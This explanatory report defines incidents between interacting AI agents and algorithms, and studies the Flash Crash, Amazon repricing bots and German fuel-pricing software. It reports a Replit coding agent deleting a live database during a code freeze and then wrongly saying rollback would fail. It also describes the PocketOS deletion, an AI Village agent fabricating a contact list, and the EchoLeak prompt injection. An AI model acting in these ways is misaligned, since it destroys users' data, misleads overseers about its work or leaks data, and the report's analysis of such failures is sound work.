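# Incident data on failures between AI agents in real deployments

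## What counts as an agent-to-agent incident

An agent-to-agent incident is an event in which harm, or a near miss, arises from the interaction of two or more autonomous systems. Such systems include trading programs on stock exchanges and bots that set prices in online shops, which companies have run for decades, as well as newer AI agents that write code, book freight and answer customers. The newer agents are built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect these agents to interact more often as firms, their suppliers and their customers all adopt them. In mid-2026, the companies they consulted still rarely connected agents to one another on purpose, though customers' personal agents had begun to appear as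 "users" of company services.

When something goes wrong between two companies' bots, there is often no public record of it. Each company logs its own system and can't see the other's logs. Public collections of AI failures rely mostly on news stories, so they usually include an event only after a customer, a researcher or a journalist has made it public. Counting the agent-to-agent incidents in those collections first requires a definition, because the everyday terms are less precise than they seem.

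### Agents, operators and providers

An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. A language-model agent does this in a loop. The model plans a step, and the harness, a layer of ordinary software around the model, turns the plan into an action such as running a command or sending a message. The result goes back to the model as new input, and the loop repeats. A program that takes one question and returns one answer doesn't have this loop.

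Reid and colleagues point out that chess engines, self-driving cars and rule-based automation also run in a loop, so the loop alone does not distinguish AI agents from older systems. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, an earlier Gradient Institute study (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), identifies the difference as adaptive decision-making, meaning that an AI agent works out its next step as it goes, while older automation follows a set plan. Programs that trade or set prices by rules a programmer fixed beforehand are better called algorithms or bots, and "autonomous system" covers both these programs and AI agents.

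The operator is the firm or person that puts an agent to work and is responsible for it. The provider is the firm that builds the AI model or system the operator uses. A single agent can have several firms behind it. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the entire live database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, along with all its backups, and the outage lasted 30 hours. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, names Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model and Cursor as the coding tool through which PocketOS used it, so three firms were behind one agent. Reid and colleagues' 2026 study likewise treats a company and its AI vendor as jointly deploying one agent.

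Each running copy of a model counts as a separate agent. Two copies of the same model, each with its own instructions and its own memory of the task, are two agents, even if one company started both.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

For the OECD, Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads directly or indirectly to harm. Four kinds of harm qualify:

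- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these. Financial loss counts as harm to property, which matters here because money is what two business agents are most likely to lose.

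Both OECD definitions explicitly cover interactions between two or more AI systems, so neither excludes agent-to-agent events. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's proposed report form, which includes an optional field for incidents linked to the interaction of several systems.

"Hazard" is a very wide category. Perset and Aranda include near misses in it, and a researcher's proof that an attack would work seems to belong there too, but the two are different kinds of evidence. In a near miss, systems in ordinary use came close to causing harm, and either a person or luck prevented it. For example, two firms' purchasing agents might confirm the same order two hundred times, and a warehouse clerk might cancel the duplicates before the lorries leave. Enough such reports would be some evidence of how systems fail in use.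 With a demonstrated vulnerability, a researcher arranged the event to show that a harm could occur, and nobody outside the test suffered it. This shows that a failure is possible, but not whether it has ever happened to anyone. Realised harm means that a real party suffered a real consequence.

Titles and headlines blur the difference between a demonstrated attack and realised harm. In June 2025, researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, an attack in which a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on anything in the email. The technique is prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it and follow it as if it were an instruction from its operator. A paper on EchoLeak calls it a "real-world" exploit in its title, and it did work against a real product. But nobody has documented a customer who lost data, so *The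 Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as demonstrated. The registry also lists a research demonstration in which attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not consented, and classifies it as realised harm.

### A test in three parts

An event is an agent-to-agent incident if it meets three conditions:

1. At least two autonomous systems took part.
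2. They were at work in the world and not in a simulation.
3. The harm, or the near miss, depended on their interaction.

An agent-to-agent incident requires a second AI agent, but a company may not know that one was involved. Reid and colleagues warn in the 2026 study that a service meant for human customers starts dealing with another agent as soon as a customer sends one, and the company does not govern that agent. If something then goes wrong, the company's records may show only a customer behaving strangely. The opposite mistake is to assume that two agents were involved when there was only one. For example, HappyRobot's AI agents negotiate freight rates for operators including DHL, but the carriers on the other side are still largely human.

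An incident must involve systems in real use, so laboratory experiments do not count, even those in which agents collude or wreck a simulated market. Such experiments can show that a mechanism exists, but the experimenter chose the agents, the rules and the stakes, so the results are not evidence of what has happened between real companies. A researcher's attack on a live product counts only if it harms someone outside the test.

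Most of the hard judgements are about what counts as interaction. Reid and colleagues include any channel through which one agent affects another, such as a message, a structured request between programs, or a file that both can edit. By this definition, two pricing bots that read each other's prices off public web pages interact, even though neither sends the other a message.

One test of whether the harm depended on the interaction is whether it would have happened with either system working alone. If an agent with bad instructions would have deleted the files anyway, the second agent is incidental. The condition clearly holds when each system did what its makers intended and the damage came from the combination. The Gradient Institute describes this possibility in its 2025 study, writing that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Cases where one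 agent makes an error and another accepts it and acts on it are less clear. They meet the condition if the second agent carried the damage further than it would otherwise have gone, and reasonable people will sometimes disagree about whether it did.

### A case that fails: the Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit, whose platform builds software from users' descriptions. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to live systems. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback to an earlier state of the data would not work. Lemkin recovered the data manually.

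The deletion caused a real, though temporary, loss in a live database, but it fails the test because only one agent took part, so the harm could not have depended on an interaction between agents. Two companies were involved, Lemkin's as operator and Replit as provider, but the database only executed the commands it received. Commercial coding tools do sometimes start extra worker agents for parts of a job. However, Fortune's account doesn't describe a second agent, and neither does *Incident 1152*, the entry on the deletion in the AI Incident Database, one of the main public collections.

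The case came to light because Lemkin had been posting about his experiment on social media. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied publicly that the deletion was unacceptable and, according to NDTV, promised a refund and a postmortem. The AI Incident Database lists five press reports as its sources for the case, but no log of the agent's commands.

The most quoted evidence is the agent's "confession" that it had destroyed months of work in seconds. The agent wrote this when Lemkin questioned it, and it was wrong about whether he could recover the data, so its explanation of why it acted deserves little weight.

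The public accounts also disagree about the outcome. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) reports "permanent data loss", while Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data. The monitor's method may explain the difference. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a language model writes each summary from three news articles when the entry is first created, and the OECD does not independently verify the information. The incident involved only one agent, a customer who published updates as he worked, and a chief executive who replied to him.

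### One operator or several

When one operator runs all the agents in an event, it can at least gather the evidence. Reid and colleagues recount an example from the AI Village, a public experiment by the group AI Digest in which agents using different companies' models share a chat and a file store. In mid-2025, an agent running OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look the list up, and that agent created an empty file with a suitable name. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, while humans repeatedly told them it did not exist.

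This is a marginal incident, since the agents were in an experiment and the main harm was wasted time. The record of it is very good, though, because the chat and the files belonged to one environment, so we can identify which agent made up the list and which made the file.

A single operator can still fail to work out what caused an event. Its logs may have gaps, or they may be complete but the decisive step may be hard to identify. There may also be no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. Better record-keeping helps in the first two cases, but in the third the most anyone can do is name all the agents that took part.

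When different organisations operate the agents, each can see only its own logs and monitoring, and neither can inspect how the other's agent works or what it was doing at the time. Reid and colleagues call this "cross-organisational opacity."

Suppose a manufacturer's agent orders parts from a supplier's agent, and both use a field called "deadline". The manufacturer's agent takes it to mean the day the parts arrive, while the supplier's agent takes it to mean the day they leave the warehouse. The parts come two days late and a production line stops. The manufacturer's log contains an order and a confirmation, so the supplier seems to have broken a promise, but the supplier's log shows an order that left on time and no sign of a problem. Both logs are accurate, and someone would have to compare them to see the misunderstanding. Without a contract or a court order, neither company has to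 show its log to the other, and if they are disputing who pays for the stoppage, neither has much reason to volunteer it.

A marketplace or exchange between the two may hold the messages sent through it. It will usually lack each agent's transcript, the stored record of that agent's inputs, reasoning and actions, where the two readings of "deadline" would appear. Transcripts also seldom reach the public. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that incident databases rely on voluntary reports and so usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning.

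### The public collections

Five collections are the obvious places to look for agent-to-agent incidents. The AI Incident Database, a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, groups public reports of harms and near harms by incident, and people review each incident before adding it. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor scans world news daily and uses language models to sort what it finds into incidents and hazards. AIAAIC is curated by hand and covers controversies as well as incidents, involving algorithms and automation as well as AI. The MIT AI Incident Tracker relabels the AI Incident Database's entries by cause and type of risk, so it adds analysis but no new events. The Agent Incident Registry is the only one of the five devoted to agents, and it separates realised harm from demonstrated vulnerabilities. Kumar and colleagues, who created it, disclose that their employer sells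 agent-security products.

An entry in any of these is a starting point. Judging a case requires knowing what happened, what records the systems and their operators kept, who held those records, and how the event came to light. How it came to light often determines how much anyone can find out about the rest. For example, a regulator can compel both companies to hand over their logs, while a customer who posts about a bad experience has only one side of the conversation.

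## Trading algorithms in the Flash Crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share and futures prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The programs involved in the Flash Crash were trading algorithms, not AI agents, but it is probably the best-documented agent-to-agent incident so far, because two regulators had legal powers over most of the firms involved. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees US share markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures. Their staffs finished a joint report at the end of September 2010. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprinted an edited summary, which gives the timing of events almost to the second.

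### A sale with no price limit

By 2:30 p.m. New York time, worries about European debt had helped push the Dow Jones index down about 2.5 per cent, and standing orders to buy E-Mini futures had already fallen to $2.65 billion, from nearly $6 billion early that morning. An E-Mini is a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies, and fund managers sell it to protect themselves against a fall in the shares they own.

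At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The regulators did not name the company, but MarketWatch noted that many people blamed Waddell & Reed, a Kansas fund manager. Waddell & Reed had said in May that it did not intentionally disrupt the markets.

The company used an algorithm that aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Within the previous year, the company had made a sale of at least this size using a mixture of manual trading and algorithms that did consider price and time. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours to sell, while the algorithm used on 6 May sold the same number in twenty minutes.

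High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very rapidly and seldom keep a large position, were among the first buyers. They built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, and they rarely hold more than three or four thousand. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them while the fund company's algorithm was still selling, and the price fell by about 3 per cent. Other firms were buying the cheaper futures and selling shares, or funds that track the same index, to profit from the difference in price. Their trades spread the fall to the stock market.

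By 2:45 too few buyers meant to keep the contracts, and the high-frequency traders began selling to each other. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of all E-Mini trading, but their combined holding grew by only about 200. CFTC economists called this "hot potato volume". Gary Gensler, then chairman of the CFTC, explained in *Remarks, Swap Execution Facility Conference* that the large sale needed buyers willing to hold the contracts for more than a few seconds. Standing orders to buy shrank to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7 per cent in fifteen seconds.

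At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where E-Minis trade, stopped trading in them for five seconds. Selling pressure eased somewhat during the pause, and more buyers appeared. Prices steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33 and soon began to rise. The fund company's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51, when prices were rising rapidly.

### Shares at a penny

Some shares fell most sharply after the futures had begun to recover. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had set their systems to pause after a large price move, and at about 2:45 p.m. many of those systems paused at about the same time. Staff then had to judge whether the prices were real, and whether the exchanges would later cancel trades and leave the firms with unwanted holdings. Several told regulators they had feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms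 resumed trading with less generous quotes, and a significant number withdrew completely.

Stub quotes were then the only prices left for some shares. Market makers are firms with a duty to quote prices at which they will buy and sell, and they could meet that duty without wanting to trade by posting stub quotes as low as a penny or as high as $100,000. Orders to sell at whatever price was available matched with these quotes. Many of these orders came from ordinary investors' stop-loss instructions, which sell a share automatically once it falls to a chosen price.

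Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level. After the market closed, the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulatory body, agreed to cancel all of them. Trades below the 60 per cent threshold stood, so an investor whose stop-loss order sold at half the 2:40 price bore the loss. The crash is therefore a case of realised harm, although more than 98 per cent of the shares traded in those twenty minutes changed hands within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price.

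The harm also depended on interaction between the algorithms, as an agent-to-agent incident requires. One firm can sensibly pause trading after a sharp price move, but when many firms pause at once, there may be nobody left to trade with. The exchange's pause helped because it stopped everyone in that market together. Within weeks, the SEC approved a similar rule for shares in the S&P 500, which halted trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10 per cent in the previous five.

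### How trading among algorithms sped up the sale

The fund company's algorithm used trading volume as a measure of how much selling the market could take. A busy market usually has more buyers, but on 6 May much of the activity came from firms passing the same contracts back and forth. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) describes a loop in which the first sales raised trading volume and the higher volume made the algorithm sell faster.

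Suppose, for example, that other investors trade 10,000 contracts every minute and an algorithm sells 9 per cent of the previous minute's total. It sells 900 in the second minute. If the buyers keep those contracts, total volume rises to 10,900 and the algorithm sells 981 in the third minute. Its sales soon level off at about 989 contracts a minute.

Now suppose high-frequency traders buy the 900 contracts and resell them among themselves, so that each one changes hands ten times within the minute. This adds 9,000 to the volume, bringing it to 19,000, so the algorithm sells 1,710 contracts in the third minute.

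| Minute | Contracts sold if buyers keep them | Contracts sold if each changes hands ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | 900 |
| 3 | 981 | 1,710 |
| 4 | 988 | 2,439 |
| 5 | 989 | 3,095 |

By the fifth minute the algorithm is selling three times as fast, though nobody wants to own more contracts. If each contract changes hands *m* times, the volume in any minute is 10,000 plus 0.09 × *m* × the previous minute's volume. The rate of selling eventually levels off if *m* is 11 or less, but if *m* is 12 or more, it keeps rising until the algorithm has nothing left to sell.

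In the real market, plenty of other trading also added to the volume. The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, or roughly 2,700 a minute, compared with an average of less than 250 a minute in the company's earlier sale.

### The dispute over the cause

CME Group, which owns the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, denied that E-Mini trading had caused the crash. Its reply, quoted in *CME Questions SEC-CFTC Flash Crash Conclusions* (2010), described the sale as a genuine hedge of part of a $75 billion portfolio. CME had an interest in defending its own market, but the regulators' figures give its position some support. The algorithm sold only 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts while prices were falling, so it sold roughly 40,000 after prices began to recover. A volume-based rule can explain the sale's speed, but it can't explain on its own why prices collapsed at first and then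 recovered while the algorithm was still selling.

The same figures are also the best evidence against CME. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who wanted to reduce their holdings for longer than a few minutes sold more than 80,000 contracts net, including the algorithm's 35,000. Investors who wanted to add to their holdings bought only about 50,000. Other traders would have behaved differently without the algorithm's sales, but those sales were larger than the gap of 30,000 between selling and buying, so they are hard to treat as a minor detail.

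Nanex, a market-data company, disputed a different part of the official account. It examined the seller's trades and argued that the algorithm had mostly posted offers and waited for buyers, while other traders had sold more aggressively into the remaining buy orders. If so, the fund company supplied the contracts, but the firms reselling them contributed more to the speed of the final drop.

The most detailed study of those firms comes from four economists who had access to the futures market's audit trail, a time-stamped record of every transaction. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by how they responded to the selling. In a 2017 version of the study, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared 6 May with the previous three days and found that high-frequency traders did not change their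 pattern of trading when prices fell.

This result is evidence against the idea that the high-frequency traders' programs malfunctioned or suddenly changed strategy. It does not fully clear the traders, because a program that sells its holdings quickly may do harm when buyers are scarce, even if it does none at other times. The study helps explain why enormous trading volume did so little to support the price. It covers only the futures market, so it does not explain the penny trades in individual shares, which regulators attributed to the withdrawal of market makers.

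In April 2015, US authorities identified another trader who may have contributed to the crash. The Department of Justice charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-Minis from his parents' house in west London, with fraud and market manipulation, including spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders you intend to cancel, to mislead other traders about how many people want to buy or sell. Sarao's program placed large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so that they were unlikely to trade.

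The CFTC alleged that Sarao ran this program for more than two hours on 6 May, with sell orders worth up to about $200 million, and switched it off at around 2:40. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016, and in January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home detention.

Sarao admitted spoofing in his guilty plea, but the plea doesn't establish how much he contributed to the crash. Other firms' programs used the list of standing orders to gauge supply and demand, so his false orders may have helped push the price down and discouraged buyers before 2:40. However, the steepest fall came after he had cancelled them, and he had used similar methods on many other days without causing a crash. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2017), Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin considered it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash. They thought the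 state of the market and a large, badly executed sale were enough to cause it.

It seems more plausible that the sale caused most of the sustained selling pressure and that high-frequency trading turned that pressure into a sudden drop. Sarao's orders probably made a fragile market somewhat worse.

### Nearly five months to reconstruct twenty minutes

The futures trading was easier to investigate than the share trading because all E-Mini trades took place on one exchange, which could supply a single record in sequence. Shares traded on many exchanges and off them, and no single record tracked an order from one place to another.

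The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes the sources that regulators had to combine before the consolidated audit trail existed. Regulators could request trade details from brokers through "electronic blue sheets", but these covered only completed trades, not changed or cancelled orders. FINRA kept its own record of orders but did not extend it to all exchange-listed shares until after the crash. Individual exchanges also kept records. These sources often used different formats and sometimes shared no field that investigators could use to match an order across them. The SEC calls combining them "cumbersome, complex, and time-consuming", and prone to error.

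The regulators' staff interviewed trading firms because trading records didn't show why so many had stopped quoting prices. The staff took nearly five months to reconstruct the worst of the trading, which lasted about twenty minutes. They published preliminary findings twelve days after the crash (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*) and the final report on 1 October.

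The official explanation did not include Sarao. A spoofed order is normally cancelled, so it does not appear in a record of completed trades, and someone has to look for it in the order data. Liam Vaughan's book *Flash Crash* (2020) gives much of the credit for this to an anonymous trader, who found the pattern in data from the day of the crash and reported it to the CFTC.

Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, calls the Flash Crash the impetus for the Consolidated Audit Trail, or CAT, a single database of orders across the US share and options markets. The SEC formally proposed the CAT on 26 May 2010, twenty days after the crash and four months before the final report, and had probably begun work on the idea earlier. The slow investigation, which is usually said to have persuaded the SEC to build the CAT, therefore can't have prompted the proposal.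 It did give the SEC a very good example of the problem the CAT was meant to solve while the agency was deciding whether to adopt the rule.

The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' detailed plan in 2016. The exchanges and FINRA reported that they had fully implemented the system in July 2024, fourteen years after the crash.

### What the Consolidated Audit Trail records

Exchanges and brokers must report to the CAT each time a customer places an order, one firm sends it to another, or someone changes it, cancels it or completes the trade. Each firm gives the order its own identifier. A FINRA subsidiary runs the database and links these identifiers so that a regulator can follow one order through several companies. A separate code lets regulators see one customer's trading across different brokers.

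The database no longer contains customers' names and addresses. The SEC had already let the exchanges stop collecting much of this information, and in January 2026 it approved a permanent change and allowed them to delete what they held. A regulator that wants to know which customer a code refers to must now ask the broker.

The CAT also excludes futures. The SEC's rule covers shares and exchange-traded options, but not E-Minis, the futures in which the Flash Crash began. If the same crash happened again, regulators could use the CAT to trace the collapse in individual shares much faster than in 2010, but they would still have to get the futures records separately and match them to the CAT data.

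Any such matching needs accurate clocks. Under a proposal the SEC published in November 2026, most firms would have to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Two firms could both obey the rule and still have records that put closely spaced events in the wrong order. In the fastest seconds of the Flash Crash, high-frequency traders alone were trading about a hundred E-Mini contracts every 50 milliseconds.

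Storing all this has cost far more than the SEC expected. In 2016 it estimated running costs of about $55.8 million a year, but the exchanges and FINRA initially approved a 2025 budget of over $248 million. Growth in trading is one reason. The original plan anticipated about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024. Spending cuts brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million, still nearly three times the original estimate.

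Some of the savings come from keeping less data. RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026) reports that the operators may now delete data more than three years old. Three years is probably enough for an investigation that starts promptly, but it may be too short for one that starts later. In the Sarao case, prosecutors did not bring charges until almost five years after the crash.

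### The legal fight over the audit trail

Most of the recent litigation has been about who should pay. On 25 July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the funding arrangement that the SEC had approved in 2023. The court found the division of costs arbitrary but left the database in place, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC's 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* says the main fault was that the SEC had not properly justified letting exchanges pass their share of the costs on to brokers.

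In March 2026 the SEC approved a temporary replacement, which splits the cost of each trade equally between the exchange or other self-regulatory body, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. Within days, the American Securities Association, a trade group, and the trading firm Citadel Securities challenged it in the same court. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supported them in May in Berry and Coleman's *Brief of the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioners* (2026). A separate lawsuit in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to require the database at all. In February 2026 the judge extended a pause in that case until mid-July.

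The SEC now wants to run the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) itself. In an August 2026 letter, Atkins said that investors and market participants wanted the SEC to take more responsibility for managing and funding it (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*). On 20 November the SEC proposed to repeal the 2012 rule and have exchanges and brokers report to it directly (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Congress would then pay for the database.

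Under the proposal, brokers would keep reporting much the same information, and the database would depend on Congress continuing to fund it. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, and Atkins expected that the transition would probably not be complete until late 2027. The audit trail therefore still exists at the end of 2026, but its funding model is temporary and its future is undecided.

### Evidence on newer AI trading agents

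Central banks and market regulators have published much more about what AI trading agents might do than about any harm they have done. In *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models could learn to exploit weaknesses in other firms' strategies and so amplify price swings. It said the models might also learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. These concerns are reasonable, but they are about possible events rather than ones the committee had investigated.

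The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 found that AI-driven investment funds replaced their holdings about once a month, while comparable actively managed funds took more than a year to do so. The AI-driven funds also traded more during the market turmoil of March 2020. Heavy trading in a crisis could add to price swings, but the IMF did not trace any particular loss to an interaction between two of these systems.

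Dou, Goldstein and Ji, in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that trading programs in a simulated market could learn, without exchanging messages, to hold back from competing with each other. Researchers have studied a similar effect in price-setting algorithms.

There is no widely known case in which a regulator has documented a real loss caused by AI trading agents interacting. One possible reason is that firms still give these agents little freedom to trade. In November 2026, Traders Magazine featured an article headlined "AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited". Another possible reason is that such an event would be hard to recognise from trading data. The Consolidated Audit Trail can show that two accounts sold heavily in the same second, but it does not collect the reasoning behind an order. An AI agent's reasons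 for selling would be in its transcript, which the trading firm holds.

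## Pricing algorithms at petrol stations and online shops

Shops and petrol stations post their prices in public and change them less often than share prices, which move too fast to follow by eye. An outsider can therefore sometimes watch two pricing bots respond to each other. Most of the evidence on pricing bots comes from such outsiders, who could see the prices but not the software that set them.

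### The $23.7 million textbook

In spring 2011, a researcher in a biology laboratory at UC Berkeley wanted a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 textbook. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Michael Eisen, the head of the laboratory, recounts how he kept checking the listing and worked out how the two sellers' bots were setting their prices.

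Once a day the first seller, profnath, set its price at 0.9983 times that of the second, bordeebook. A few hours later bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each round multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684. At that rate a price doubles roughly every three days.

The more expensive copy cost $2,198,177.95 on the first day, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. One round of repricing raises it to about $2.79 million and a second to $3,536,675, within a dollar of the price Eisen saw at the end of the next day. Ten rounds raise it to $23.7 million, and the listing peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, presumably because a person had noticed, and bordeebook's soon followed, falling to $134.97.

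Both rules make some sense on their own. Profnath wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small amount. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't have the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone placed an order, so it needed a mark-up to cover the cost. Two such rules push prices up whenever the product of their multipliers is more than 1. Since profnath undercut its rival by only 0.17 per cent, almost any mark-up by bordeebook would have made prices climb, though a smaller one would have made them climb more slowly.

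The loop clearly involved two autonomous systems in real use, and neither price would have risen this way without the other. But it may not have harmed anyone. Eisen describes no sale at these prices, and a buyer could still get a used copy for about $35. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers of interacting AI systems, calls the episode "amusing and fortunately harmless".

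The textbook incident could still count as a near miss, probably because of the early prices rather than the $23 million peak. Someone might well have paid $300 for a copy, whereas nobody was likely to pay $23 million by accident. A copy that started at $134.97 would have passed $300 on the fourth round and reached the peak after about 51 rounds, or seven weeks. If the two bots started from ordinary prices, the amounts they charged in the first days would have looked merely expensive, and a buyer who overpaid then would have had no reason to suspect that the bots were driving each other's prices up.

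The case came to light because Eisen was curious and wrote about it on his blog on 22 April 2011. CNN covered it three days later, as the bookseller Dan Gregory (2011) noted in *The Genetics of Book Price Design*. Eisen needed no records from Amazon or the sellers because the two pricing rules were simple enough to work out from the public page. He doubted that he had found the only such spiral, and pointed out that one with more than two sellers might be harder to work out.

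### Which petrol stations had the software

Drivers in Germany have paid prices set by algorithms. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how petrol stations' margins (the gap between the pump price and the wholesale price) changed after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. The study is the main field evidence that pricing algorithms can weaken competition when rival sellers use them.

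Unlike the Amazon bots, the software learns. Robert Clark and Daniel Ershov, who co-wrote the study with two others, describe how it works in a separate article (Clark and Ershov 2023, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*). A program first trains on past prices, sales and costs, including competitors' prices. It then sets a price, measures how much the station sells, and uses the result to choose the next price. The developers say most of their customers let it run without human intervention.

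Since August 2013, German law has required petrol stations to report every price change in real time to the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels, which is part of the Bundeskartellamt, the national competition authority. The authorities had been worried about high prices and tacit collusion, in which competitors keep prices high without ever agreeing to. The unit passes the prices on to websites, phone apps and satellite navigation systems so that drivers can find cheap petrol. The reports also made it possible for researchers to study this market. The 2021 draft of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues) used the records for every station in the country from January 2016 to December 2018.

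Few markets have a public record like this, and researchers studying ordinary shops normally have to collect prices one website at a time. The German law may also have helped the algorithms. Clark and Ershov point out that compulsory reporting provides pricing software with training data and complete information on competitors' prices.

The records did not include what software each station used. Companies seldom disclose this, as Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*, explain, so the researchers had to infer it from changes in how each station behaved. In the version that the journal accepted, they looked at four things:

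- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how quickly it responded when a competitor changed theirs
- how strongly its prices responded to sudden changes in the price of crude oil
- how strongly they responded to local weather

For each station, the researchers used a statistical test to find the week in which each of the four measures changed most sharply. A single measure could change for many reasons, such as a new manager, so they classed a station as an adopter only if at least two measures changed within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations met this standard. Most of the changes happened in the summer of 2017, when the developers' publicity suggests the software was becoming widely available.

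Simply comparing adopters with other stations would still have been misleading, since a station with an ambitious manager might both buy software and earn more for other reasons. The researchers therefore used adoption across the whole brand. If a large share of a brand's stations had adopted, head office had probably encouraged them, perhaps with training or a subsidy. This encouragement makes a station more likely to adopt but shouldn't depend on what is happening there. Economists call such a variable an instrument.

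### What happened to margins

Clark and Ershov put the average rise in margins after stations adopted pricing algorithms at roughly 15 per cent. Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. Clark and Ershov put the rise at almost 40 per cent where all had adopted, compared with similar markets where none had.

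This pattern matters more than the size of either figure. Margins rose only when algorithms faced each other, which is good evidence that the effect came from their interaction, as an agent-to-agent incident requires. Software can also raise profits in ways unrelated to competitors, for example by predicting when drivers will pay more, but those gains should also have appeared at stations with no competitors and at stations that were the only ones in town to adopt the software.

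The percentages changed considerably between drafts, and other authors still quote the early ones, usually from the working paper (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*). A July 2020 draft by Assad and colleagues has different figures again.

| Version | Average rise in margins | Rise where all stations in a small market adopted |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 draft | 12% | nearly 30% |
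| 2020 working paper | 9% | 28% |
| January 2021 draft | about 9% | about 38% |
| Version accepted by the journal | about 15% | almost 40% |

The method also changed. The 2021 draft used three signs of adoption rather than four, including the average size of price changes, which the accepted version dropped. The draft classed about 30 per cent of stations as adopters. Its small markets had exactly two stations, while the accepted version also included markets with three. The basic pattern reassuringly held in both versions, but the exact percentages clearly depend on how the researchers identified adopters, so they are not firm enough to rely on heavily.

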